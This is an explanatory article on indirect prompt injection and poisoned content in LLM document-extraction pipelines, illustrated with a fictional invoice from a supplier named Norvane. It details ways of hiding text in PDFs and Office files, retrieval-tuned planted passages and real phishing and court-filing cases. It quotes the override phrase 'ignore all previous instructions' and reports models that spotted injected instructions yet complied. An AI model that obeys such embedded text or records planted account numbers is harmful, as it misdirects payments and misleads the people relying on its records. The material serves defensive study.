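# Hidden instructions and poisoned content in documents read by language models: detection, provenance and source trust scores

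## How documents become records, and where an attacker can interfere

Organisations use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to turn documents into structured records. The model receives the text of an invoice, a contract or a table of benefit rates and returns the facts in it as named fields, which other software can store and act on. Whoever writes the document therefore writes part of the model's input, and can plant an *embedded instruction*, text meant to change what the model does. An attack through content the model is processing for someone else is called an *indirect prompt injection*. The writer can also plant *poisoned content*, false or distorted material that the model then records or repeats, with or without an embedded instruction.

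Take a company that pays a few thousand suppliers. Invoices arrive by email, and an *extraction pipeline*, meaning the whole chain from file to finished record, takes four fields from each one: supplier, total, bank account and due date. Today's invoice comes from a supplier we can call Norvane Packaging. It asks for €18,400, payable to an account ending in 2291, by 31 January. Pipelines like this work well when nobody interferes. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, tried two older models on realistic synthetic invoices from the Spanish electricity market. With good prompts the models reached F1 scores of 97.6% and 96.1%. (F1 falls both when a model returns wrong values and when it leaves out right ones.)

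### From file to payment

The Norvane invoice starts as a PDF, which is essentially a set of instructions for drawing characters in a given font and colour at given coordinates. The file still holds everything the sender put into it, including any text too small, too pale or too far off the page for a person to see. It holds no reliable evidence of who made it, because the sender's address is in the email and anyone can type anything into a PDF's author field.

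The *parser* turns the file into text for the model. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) splits this job into selecting which parts of the file to read, interpreting the stored values, and putting text from a two-dimensional page into a single order. At each step the result can differ from what a person sees on screen, which Li calls an *extraction divergence*. In one example, a budget cell stores 1,000,000 with a number format that divides by a thousand for display, so Excel shows $1,000 while widely used parsers give the model 1,000,000.

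Some layout survives parsing. Gómez and Sánchez converted their invoices to Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings and tables, though their tool lost any text in margins, images or graphics. Parsing also often removes the evidence that text was hidden. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that flattening a PDF can discard the coordinates, rendering modes and font evidence that would show a sentence was never visible. Scanned invoices need optical character recognition (OCR) first, and *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) notes that errors from that stage carry over to the model. A pipeline can skip the parser and give the model pictures of the pages, but Li estimates that this costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting text, which is why most applications extract text.

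The pipeline then cuts the text into *segments*, which can be paragraphs, table rows or chunks of a set length. Each segment loses its surroundings, so a row reading "18,400" may be separated from the heading that gives the currency. A segment taken from a forwarded email or a colleague's comment within the document looks like any other, unless the pipeline has labelled it with its source.

The segments of a single invoice can go straight to the model. Larger jobs need a further step because a model can take in only a limited number of *tokens* (words or fragments of words) at once, a limit called its *context window*. To compare each invoice with the supplier's contract and years of correspondence, the company would use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software fetches the few segments most relevant to a question and gives the model only those. The software converts every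 segment into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map, so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. It then converts the question in the same way and fetches the nearest segments.

Closeness on this map reflects a statement's subject and wording, not whether it is true or who made it. An attacker can exploit this by writing text that resembles a question users are likely to ask. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted false statements of this kind in an AI assistant's stored memory. With no defence switched on, a false statement came first in the search results for all 120 questions.

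The next step is to assemble the prompt. In Gómez and Sánchez's pipeline, it contains the task instructions, the document text and a schema that lists and describes the wanted fields. Software joins these parts into one sequence of tokens. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the property that makes injection possible, because the operator's instructions and the retrieved text arrive in the same stream and the model has no built-in mechanism for telling trusted instructions from untrusted content. A developer can put markers around the invoice text, but the markers are tokens too. If information about who wrote the text has survived this far, the model receives it only as more text.

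The model returns a record with four values, usually in JSON, a standard format for named fields. Most pipelines check the record before using it. The system in *COVE* (2026) confirms that the expected fields are present and have the right types, such as a number for the total. *Automated Invoice Data Extraction* (2025) also describes arithmetic checks that the line items add up to the total and that the tax matches the stated rate. These checks catch many honest mistakes, but they do little to protect the bank account number, the field a thief cares about most, because an attacker's account number has the correct format and no sum on the invoice depends on it.

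The payment system acts on whatever the record contains. Fraud at this stage is older than language models. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* relays the Australian Cyber Security Centre's account of criminals who pose as a supplier, or take over a supplier's email account, and change the banking details. Small firms are frequent targets because they often accept such changes by email without verifying them independently. Calling Norvane on a number already on file would expose a changed bank account however it got into the record, but nobody is there to make that call when a pipeline feeds payments directly.

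### Three kinds of damage

An attack can give the model a new task. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes the intended task as an instruction *s*, some data *x* and a correct response *r*. For the Norvane invoice, *s* asks for the four fields and *x* is the invoice text. The attacker adds to *x* a separator, a string meant to pull the model away from the original task, followed by a new instruction with its own data. The attack succeeds if the model returns the answer to the added instruction instead of *r*. The addition might be an instruction in white type to mark the invoice as already approved.

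Criminals have hidden instructions for AI systems in fake invoice emails. SC World's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports a September 2025 email that posed as a Booking.com invoice and contained hidden text telling AI scanners to classify it as harmless. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. Financial controllers received fake invoices for around $88,000, in messages that also contained an invisible instruction for any AI agent reading the inbox.

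The model can also record a false value while doing its job properly. Suppose the invoice falsely says, in ordinary type, that Norvane has changed banks, and gives a thief's account ending in 7730. The model reports the account on the invoice, as its task requires. The invoice contains no instruction for a detector to find, and an employee reading it might be fooled as well.

The model can also miss a true value. Say the invoice is a Word file showing a €3,000 credit in a text box that the parser skips. A person reading the page would pay €15,400, but the record lists €18,400. Li examined ten widely used parsers for Office files and found 12 kinds of location where at least one parser drops text that a person can see, and 19 where at least one picks up text that a person cannot. Omissions are easy to overlook because a record with a missing credit looks complete. They also happen without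 an attacker. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson and Pennington, 2026) scores omitted values separately from invented ones, and none of the models tested produced a valid record for a financial report with 369 fields.

### Who can write into a document

The most obvious attacker is an outside sender. In the threat model of *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026), which includes external invoices among its examples, this person controls the file but not the instructions the company gives its model. Control of the file is enough to attempt an attack. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports hidden injections in about 1% of 196,682 real résumés. More than 90% of the injections contained no explicit instruction; applicants had hidden extra skills or invented experience for the software to pick up. The rate may not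 carry over to invoices, but it is one of the few measurements of how often outsiders do this in practice.

An outside attacker may not need to send a document. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, tested a bank's assistant by sending a customer €0.02 with an instruction in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description with the rest of the transaction data.

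A contributor to a shared page has wider reach, because one planted text can affect every user whose question retrieves it. Ahmed and colleagues list product reviews, support tickets and indexed web pages as legitimate routes into the collection that a RAG system searches. The equivalent for our company would be an internal page of supplier bank details that suppliers can update through a portal.

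Another possible attacker is an insider with valid credentials, either a dishonest employee or a criminal using an employee's stolen password. Karunanidhi assumes in the tests that attackers cannot raise the trust level attached to what they write. An insider does not need to raise it, because a false account number entered through the finance team's own login receives the finance team's label.

### Measuring attacks and defences

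Many defences are detectors, which flag suspicious documents and let the rest through. Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested one on 2,919 PDFs, of which 973 carried a hidden instruction:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden instruction | 971 | 2 |
| Harmless | 78 | 1,868 |

*Recall*, the share of attacks that the detector flags, is 99.8% (971 of 973). The *false positive rate*, the share of harmless items it flags, is 4.0% (78 of 1,946). *Precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is 92.6% (971 of 1,049).

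Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are, and a third of the PDFs in this test were attacks. If only 1% were attacks, as in the résumé study, and the detector's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, only one flag in five would be right. In 10,000 documents, the detector would catch nearly all of the 100 attacks but also flag about 400 harmless files. Shire and Kim (2026) did the same calculation for their own detector in *PIDS-Bench*. Its precision fell from 0.893 with one attack in ten items to 0.070 with one in a thousand. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) argues on these grounds that a detector's performance at a very low false positive rate is what matters in deployment.

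Researchers most often report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the system produces the attacker's chosen result. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, reduced it from 71.4% to 11.3% with a three-layer defence that had a false positive rate of 4.8%. Definitions vary, so figures from different papers are hard to compare. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) counts a case as a success if any of several attempts works, while *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) counts every attack that its detector fails to flag, whether or not a model would have obeyed it.

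The larger problem is that attack success rate doesn't measure how much a defence disrupts normal use. A pipeline that returned a blank record for every invoice would have an attack success rate of zero. Jia and colleagues found that PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, caught every attack in one benchmark but also flagged 89% of the clean data. Defences can also make answers less accurate. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested eight configurations of a defence for a system that answers questions about building rules. Every configuration that included the layer applied at the answer-writing stage lost between 58 and 74 percentage points of accuracy on questions that nobody had attacked. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers Google's own models, directly measures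 one such harm, how often a defence makes the model return an empty answer.

Karunanidhi proposes a different measure, *utility retained*, which is the share of normal accuracy that survives an attack:

utility retained = accuracy under attack ÷ accuracy with no attack

False statements making up 1.2% of the assistant's memory cut its accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300, so it retained 35% of its utility (0.300/0.850). Only part of that loss came from the assistant repeating the attacker's answers. Planted text can also displace the true evidence and leave the system with no answer, which would count as a failed attack in the attack success rate. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the two terms of this kind of ratio separately, as benign utility and utility under attack.

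Reports of utility retained also need to give the defended system's accuracy when nobody is attacking it. Karunanidhi ran one test with no planted statements, in which the true answers had arrived through a channel labelled untrusted. A defence that ranked untrusted material lower reduced accuracy from 0.858 to 0.042. The assistant said that it did not know in nearly all of its answers.

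## Embedded instructions: when a model obeys the text it was asked to read

A hidden line telling the model to mark the Norvane invoice as approved works only if the model obeys it. Early chatbots with web access were easy to steer this way. In March 2023 Mark Riedl, a professor of computer science at Georgia Tech, added invisible text to his personal web page asking Microsoft's Bing chatbot to describe him as a time travel expert, and it did. A month earlier, Kai Greshake and colleagues had described the general problem that an attacker can take control of an application built on a language model by planting text where the application will read it. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* credits Greshake with coining the term "indirect prompt injection".

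### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

The usual explanation is that the weakness comes from how language models work, so better products can reduce it but not remove it. The argument has three premises:

1. The operator's instructions and the document reach the model as one sequence of tokens.
2. Training has taught the model to follow instructions, and the model has to find them by reading.
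3. No hard boundary inside the model stops text from one source having the effect of text from another.

If all three are true, the model has to infer which parts of its input are instructions, and anyone who writes part of the input can try to mislead it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) makes the first and third points about AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions.

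Databases once had a similar problem. Programmers built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, and attackers typed commands of their own. The fix was to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no separate channel, because it processes an invoice and a request with the same mechanism.

The premises show only that a model's resistance depends on learned judgement, which can fail. People also take in orders and information through the same eyes, and they usually tell them apart. How often a model's judgement fails has to be measured, and developers have several ways to make failures rarer or less harmful.

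### Marking untrusted text

A developer can mark which tokens came from the document. For example, the prompt might put an invoice between two markers and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. An attacker who knows the markers can type the closing one, then add text that appears to be outside the document. Better versions therefore use a new random marker for each invoice, or insert a special character between all the document's words.

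Marking external text gives a model better evidence of where the text came from, but the model still has to act on that evidence. Gupta and Tembey tested two mid-sized open-weight models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, with 2,000 attacks each. Every prompt stated the trusted task first and put the attack below a label reading "External content". The Qwen model followed 800 of the attacks and the Gemma model 569. Some of these attacks succeeded only after the researchers replaced failed versions with stronger ones. If all of those are counted as failures, the success rates are about 37% and 17%. The system message told the models only to be helpful assistants and didn't warn them about external content, so the study tested the weakest form of marking.

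Work by Ye and colleagues (2026), which Gupta and Tembey summarise, suggests why labels can fail. Ye and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to measure how strongly the model represented a piece of text as written by the user. They then applied the probes to injected text that had arrived through a less trusted channel. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the text scored lowest on this measure and 70% of the time when it scored highest. This is a correlation, but it fits the view that models infer a text's source partly from how it is written, which the attacker controls.

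### Training models to rank their sources

The second premise no longer describes how models are trained. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed teaching models an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank anything in a document or tool result. Training gives the model examples where these sources conflict and rewards it for following the higher-ranked one.

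Models with this sort of training resist most attacks, but they do less well when the attack arrives in a document. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Sol, which show 99.99% robustness to direct injection, where the attack comes in the conversation itself, and 97.13% to indirect injection. Direct attacks therefore succeeded about one time in 10,000, and indirect ones about one time in 35. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier OpenAI model. One likely reason for the gap is that a document is supposed to affect the answer, so the model can't simply ignore it.

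A hierarchy also only settles conflicts between instructions. An instruction in the invoice to email the customer list to a stranger plainly conflicts with the task of extracting four fields. But the invoice could instead contain a hidden note that the account number at the top is out of date and the correct one ends in 7730. This note appears to help with the task. Genuine suppliers write notes like this, and a good clerk would take account of them. Ranking the company's instructions above the invoice doesn't determine which of the invoice's two account numbers the model should return.

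Making models less likely to follow embedded instructions also has a drawback, because agents often need to follow instructions they find, such as the setup steps in a software manual. Gupta and Tembey cite the AgentDyn benchmark, which showed that defences that did well on fixed tests could block helpful external instructions in more changeable settings.

### Separating reading from authority

Developers can also limit what a fooled model can do. In one design, the model that reads the untrusted text has no tools and no authority to act. It passes a restricted result to ordinary software, or to a second model that can act but never receives the document.

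The invoice pipeline is already close to this, since other software handles the payment. If a fixed output schema limits the model to filling in four fields, an embedded instruction cannot make it send an email, open a web page or delete a file. Strict types also help, since a date or amount field has no room for an instruction aimed at the next system.

A free-text "notes" field in the schema could carry an instruction from the first model to the second, and so could the supplier's name if the software accepts any string. An "approved" field would be worse, because the invoice's author could use it to try to approve the invoice. Approval should come from a system that doesn't read the document.

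No schema prevents a wrong value in a valid field, such as the account ending in 7730 instead of 2291. The attacker doesn't need tools because the company's own payment system will send the money. In this pipeline, isolation prevents most of what an embedded instruction could do, but not the most profitable attack, which is redirecting a payment.

### What counts as an embedded instruction

Text is an embedded instruction if it tries to change what the model does, not only what it reports. Grammar is a poor guide to this. "Pay to the account below" is an order, but it appears on many genuine invoices and addresses the customer. It is ordinary content because the model's job is only to use it to find the right account number. A filter that flagged every imperative sentence would flag much of the company's post. The case is harder if the company replaces its pipeline with an agent that can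 make payments, because the agent acts for the customer the sentence addresses. Whether the agent should comply depends on what the company has authorised it to pay.

A security paper may quote an embedded instruction word for word without directing it at a model. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched web pages for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and found 31,206 matches. Two reviewers then checked, in groups of similar cases and sometimes one by one, whether each text functioned as an instruction to an automated system or only described, quoted or explained one. Just under half, 15,387, functioned as instructions. Many of the rest came from tutorials, documentation and source code. Excluding such text is sensible for counting attacks, but a pipeline can't simply exempt quotations, because an attacker can put a working instruction in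 quotation marks and a model may still follow it.

Some people plant embedded instructions for good reasons. Conference organisers worry about reviewers who upload a manuscript to a chatbot and submit whatever comes back. One countermeasure is to hide a line in the manuscript that asks any AI reviewer to include a marker phrase, which exposes the reviewer. The line is an embedded instruction whatever its author's motive, because it changes what the chatbot writes and the person using the chatbot didn't ask for it. A detector that looks for embedded instructions should therefore flag the line, even though the organisers would prefer it to go undetected.

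The hardest case is an algebra quiz described in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026). Howard gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, a PDF with five visible problems plus an optional challenge, and asked for a complete answer sheet. A second version looked identical on the page, but its extractable text also contained a sixth problem, a quadratic equation, and requests for the assistant to identify itself and provide a cryptographic signature. Both assistants solved the sixth problem and noted that it wasn't on the visible page.

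The request for a signature is clearly an embedded instruction, because an answer sheet doesn't need to be signed. It is best to count the sixth problem as one too, even though it asks for exactly the kind of work the user wanted, in the same words as the visible problems. It added work to a task that the user, looking at the page, would have thought complete with five answers and the challenge. A detector could not recognize this from the wording and would have to compare the page with the extracted text.

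An invoice can contain something similar. A hidden extra row for €950 of handling charges looks like any other row to a model asked to list what Norvane is charging for, so the model would include it while doing its job correctly. The row contains no order, yet it has much the same effect as the sixth problem, which blurs the line between an embedded instruction and poisoned content.

### Present, recognised and followed

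Studies of embedded instructions don't always measure the same thing. They may measure whether the instruction is present in the model's input, whether the model recognises it (for instance, by warning the user), or whether the model follows it. Gupta and Tembey count an attack as successful only if the response materially carries out the injected instruction, so quoting, translating or refusing it doesn't count.

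Both of Howard's assistants recognised the hidden material and followed only part of it. Neither complied with the signature request or visibly identified itself. The result comes from a single document, and Howard recorded only one run for each assistant with each version of the quiz, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

Larger studies confirm that a model can recognise an injected instruction and still fail to defend against it. Dong and colleagues (2026), as reported by Gupta and Tembey, examined 634 steps in which a small Qwen model had met an injection and a probe had detected signs of it in the model's internal state. In 47% of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took a non-defensive action. In another 31%, it didn't discuss the risk at all. Khodayari and colleagues found six cases in which a model identified a malicious instruction and complied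 anyway, for example by switching to German or by returning the requested output with a warning.

In a chat, a model can warn the user, but the invoice record has only four fields, none of them for warnings. A model that detects a hidden line must either leave it unreported or break the schema. Adding a field for suspicious text would be easy, but it would stay empty if the model followed an instruction without detecting it.

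### How common embedded instructions are

The best evidence from the open web comes from Khodayari and colleagues. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, or 1.2 billion URLs. They confirmed 12,075 embedded instructions on 9,676 pages, roughly eight pages per million. They found more using two search engines that scan internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387.

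About 70% of these instructions were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's code, metadata, and HTTP headers (technical information a server sends with a page). Most of those in the displayable part of a page were hidden with styling, and the researchers could confirm only 236 as visible to a visitor. Sites rarely used their own wording, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of all instances. On the pages from Common Crawl, site operators had supplied about four in five of the instructions.

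The largest group of these instructions, 8,469 in all, was meant to make the model produce garbage, such as strings of random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material from reuse, and 3,100 to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Some instructions had more than one aim. So embedded instructions on the web mostly come from site owners who want AI systems to leave their pages alone or fail when reading them.

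These figures are a lower bound, because a search for known phrases misses new, disguised or non-English wording. They are also a poor guide to invoices. The 1% rate that Zhang and colleagues found among résumés suggests that people have more reason to tamper with a document when they stand to gain from it, and a supplier's invoice involves more money than most web pages.

### How often models comply

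Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the instructions worked. They selected 100 distinct instructions, each with the page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text with the code stripped out, the HTML code, the server's full raw response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers checked all 5,200 runs by hand and found that the models followed the embedded instruction in 81 of them (1.6%).

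| Form of the page | Instruction followed | Run failed with an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Browser snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models were the most vulnerable, following 8% of the instructions in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The researchers think that HTML and snapshots protect the model because they preserve signs that text was hidden, which plain text removes. Some of the apparent protection comes from errors, since HTML and raw responses were often too long for the model to process. The snapshot is the fairer comparison because it rarely failed, and models still followed instructions in it less than a third as often as in plain text.

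This is awkward for document pipelines, because most turn files into plain or lightly formatted text and many use small models to save money. The 3.9% figure may even be too low for them. Converting a page to text discards its HTTP headers, so any of the 100 instructions in a header would never have reached the model in that form.

More carefully written instructions work far more often. *IntraGuard* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents hidden instructions that conference organisers can add to manuscripts, and tests them in 17,844 cases across seven commercial chatbot settings and 12 publication venues. Instructions to refuse or give a warning worked 76% of the time, and instructions to include a marker phrase worked 84% of the time.

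The web study and *IntraGuard* used different models, documents and tasks, so the gap between 1.6% and 84% has several possible causes. The difference in instructions probably explains much of it. Nearly all the web instructions were attempts to replace the model's task outright, often with some version of "ignore all previous instructions", which developers have spent years training models to resist. A request to include a harmless phrase in a review barely conflicts with the model's task. An instruction to swap one account number for another is closer to that kind of request, so the low compliance rates on the web are weak evidence that models would resist it.

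### Whether planted text gets retrieved

When a pipeline processes every invoice, an instruction in any of them reaches the model. In a RAG system, the instruction reaches the model only if it is in one of the few segments the software retrieves. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that earlier experiments often skipped this retrieval step, for example by having the user ask about the latest email when that was the malicious one.

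Researchers tested whether search software would retrieve malicious text planted in 11 standard document collections, using natural questions. The software never retrieved text that hadn't been adapted to the question, because enough genuine documents were always closer to the subject. When the researchers added a short passage tuned to bring the text close to a chosen question, the software retrieved it almost every time, across eight embedding models. The tuning needed only ordinary paid access to the embedding model and cost as little as $0.21 per question. In one full test, a single planted email led GPT-4o, now an old model, to leak login keys in more than 80% of attempts.

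The attacker does have to guess what users will ask, but that isn't difficult for a company's payment system, because somebody will eventually ask for Norvane's bank details.

### Documented cases

Most public cases concern documents that their authors expected an AI system to judge or summarise. Academic publishing has large-scale examples. According to Ma and colleagues, the organisers of ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, used injection techniques to catch reviewers who broke its rules, and rejected the submissions of 398 of them without review. The organisers' instructions clearly worked on chatbots in ordinary use, which few laboratory studies can show.

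Job applicants also use embedded instructions to promote themselves. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 instructions on web pages promoting a job candidate to AI screening tools. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) relays an example from the security company Barracuda of a résumé with a hidden instruction to rate the applicant 10 out of 10.

In August 2026, Schneier (2026), in *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, cited a report by the news site 404 Media about a person who had hidden a line in a legal filing telling AI systems to take that person's side. Commenters on the post quoted the judge as dismissing the idea that it was a joke and requiring the plaintiff to file on paper from then on. Printing is a crude defence, but it removes text that no one can see.

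Criminals have also combined hidden instructions with ordinary phishing. Mascellino describes an email that Barracuda analysed in October 2026. It carried a malicious attachment for the recipient and a hidden instruction for the recipient's AI assistant. The instruction could lead the assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda sells email security and did not say how widespread the campaign was, so its report is little evidence of how common the technique is.

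Another Barracuda example closely resembles the Norvane invoice. An invoice email contained hidden instructions for the AI assistant summarising it to add a false priority action, a change to the supplier's payment details. The assistant didn't need access to the bank, because an employee who trusted the summary would make the transfer.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, can access private data. Chang and colleagues describe a flaw called EchoLeak that let an attacker extract sensitive information from it with one malicious email, even if the user never interacted with the email.

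### How well current models resist

Leading models have become much more resistant to embedded instructions over the past two years. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* covers Google DeepMind's early work on the problem. According to SecurityWeek, one test used an attack that keeps generating new instructions, discards those that fail and refines the promising ones. In an email task, it succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Results for models from 2026 are far better, according to the figures below from VentureBeat, The Decoder and Cross.

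| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with extra safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.8% |
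| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 2.9% |

Gray Swan is a security company whose test covers indirect injection in general. The tests differ too much for the table to be used to rank the companies against each other, and the developers have since released newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in November 2026. OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

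An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. With an independent 17.8% chance per attempt, 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 would almost certainly have succeeded in every scenario. They succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios, so the model must have resisted repeated attempts in some scenarios but not in others. An attacker who can practise will look for scenarios where the attack works. Someone targeting our company could practise in private on the same commercial model, then send one invoice.

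Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a score of zero would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. OpenAI conceded in December 2025, according to The Decoder, that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Google says it is not the kind of problem one solves and moves on from.

The coding, browser and computer-use tests also cover a different kind of attack from the one the invoice pipeline faces. They test agents with tools, where a successful attack typically makes the agent do something the user never requested. The model reading Norvane's invoice always has to return an account number, and the attacker only wants to change the number.

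## Hidden text, and comparing what people see with what models read

One way to change the account number is to add a second one that the parser extracts but a person won't see. An employee who opens the Norvane invoice sees only the account ending in 2291. The model's input also contains an account ending in 7730, with a note saying it is the current one. The employee and the model read the same file through different software, so this works without tampering with the parser or the model.

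### What counts as a divergence

Finding an extraction divergence means comparing the parser's text with what a person sees. Li treats what a person sees as whatever an ordinary program shows by default. The choice of program matters because Microsoft Office and LibreOffice can display the same file differently. The default view matters because anyone can reveal the hidden rows in a spreadsheet, but few people think to look.

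Many divergences are harmless, such as a page number that the parser leaves out. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* sets two conditions to identify the ones that matter. The extracted text should be *sound*, meaning it contains no significant claim that is absent from the page or contradicts it, and *complete*, meaning it omits nothing on the page that would change the result. A claim is significant if it affects the answer to the task, so almost any claim about the amount or the account on an invoice is significant.

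Soundness fails when the parser extracts text that readers don't see, such as a hidden spreadsheet row or a sentence in white type, and completeness fails when it drops visible text. Word files store headers, footers and footnotes separately from the main text, and some parsers read only the main text. One of Li's test files, a pump manual, gave the maximum safe pressure in a footer, and one of these parsers omitted it.

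Visible text can also reach the model with a different meaning. A parser may return a number as the file stores it rather than as the page displays it. It may also change the reading order. PowerPoint files record the position of each text box but not the order in which to read them, so every parser has to choose one. Li built a slide on which three boxes in a row read "Contractor indemnifies Client". Moving the boxes by amounts too small to see could make a parser return "Client indemnifies Contractor", which puts the liability on the other party.

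### Ways of hiding text

The simplest way to hide text is to match its colour to the background. In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers 84,250 reais over a sentence in white type on a white background that told AI systems how to assess their case, according to Lrytas' *Nematomas sakinys PDF faile gali apgauti DI* (2026). Invisible text still takes up space, which can reveal it. Strange white gaps exposed a hidden instruction in another court filing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*.

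Other methods shrink the text until it looks like a speck or a thin line, or place it beyond the edge of the page. A sender can also cover text with an image or put it in a layer that is switched off. Senders don't need to disguise text in metadata, because document properties, image descriptions and comments in a web page's code don't appear on the page.

A font can also make a page show one word while the parser extracts another. A file stores each character as a code, and the font determines which shape to draw for it. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025) describes fonts that draw the wrong shape, such as a "b" for the code that means "a". A search for invisible text would find nothing, because all the text is visible.

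Khodayari and colleagues counted the methods used to hide instructions in parts of web pages that a browser would otherwise display. The most common was low contrast (2,397 cases), followed by covering the text with something else (1,860), placing it outside the visible area (1,802) and shrinking it (1,358). Many instructions were hidden by several methods at once, so a detector that recognises only one method could still catch some instructions that also use others.

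Whether hidden text reaches the model depends on the parser. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, planted six instructions in a fake council web page about bin collections. The text extractor dropped the ones in a code comment and an image description. It kept the white text, text in a one-pixel box, text marked as not for display, and a visible note, and all four looked like ordinary page text when they reached the model. By contrast, Microsoft's markitdown, one of the parsers Li tested, extracts image descriptions from PowerPoint files. A company therefore can't tell which methods would work against its pipeline without testing its own parser.

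### Attacks on Office files

Hidden text in an Office file can carry an instruction. *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes one that made Microsoft 365 Copilot alter a report's figures. Li's study, published in November 2026, shows how much an attacker can do without an instruction.

Li looked for the places where an Office file can hold text, partly by analysing the parsers' source code, then put a unique marker string in each place, ran ten parsers and checked which markers came out. This produced the 31 kinds of location mentioned earlier, 19 where parsers expose hidden text and 12 where they lose visible text. PowerPoint parsers mainly added hidden text, while Word parsers mainly lost visible text. Two popular Word parsers each dropped six kinds of visible text, including headers, footers and text boxes.

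The most effective attack used a feature that many honest spreadsheets contain. The budget cell described earlier has a number format ending in a comma, which makes Excel divide the stored number by a thousand before displaying it:

1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000, displayed as $1,000

Six of the seven spreadsheet parsers ignored the format and returned 1,000,000, while Apache Tika returned $1,000. Accountants use such formats to show figures in thousands, normally under a heading so that readers know $1,000 means a million, but the attacker leaves the heading out.

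A supplier could use the same trick on an invoice. If the total is stored as 18,400 but displayed as €18.40, an employee would approve a small payment, and the record would contain an ordinary-looking one a thousand times larger. Checking the total against the line items wouldn't help if they had the same format. In one of Li's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 made this check, but the parser had inflated the line items too, so the model concluded that the inflated total was correct.

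In October 2026, Li tried five kinds of crafted file on four chat assistants (Microsoft 365 Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude) and four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot CLI and Google's Antigravity). The prompts were ordinary requests, such as "Summarize this file", and none of the files contained an embedded instruction. An attack counted as successful if the answer gave the attacker's version without mentioning any discrepancy. Across 400 trials, 64% succeeded.

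| What the crafted file did | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Displayed a number at a different scale from the stored one | 88% |
| Hid a false claim | 65% |
| Hid the prefix "un" before the visible word "authorized" | 61% |
| Put a safety limit where some parsers don't look | 58% |
| Positioned text boxes so that a clause came out reversed | 50% |

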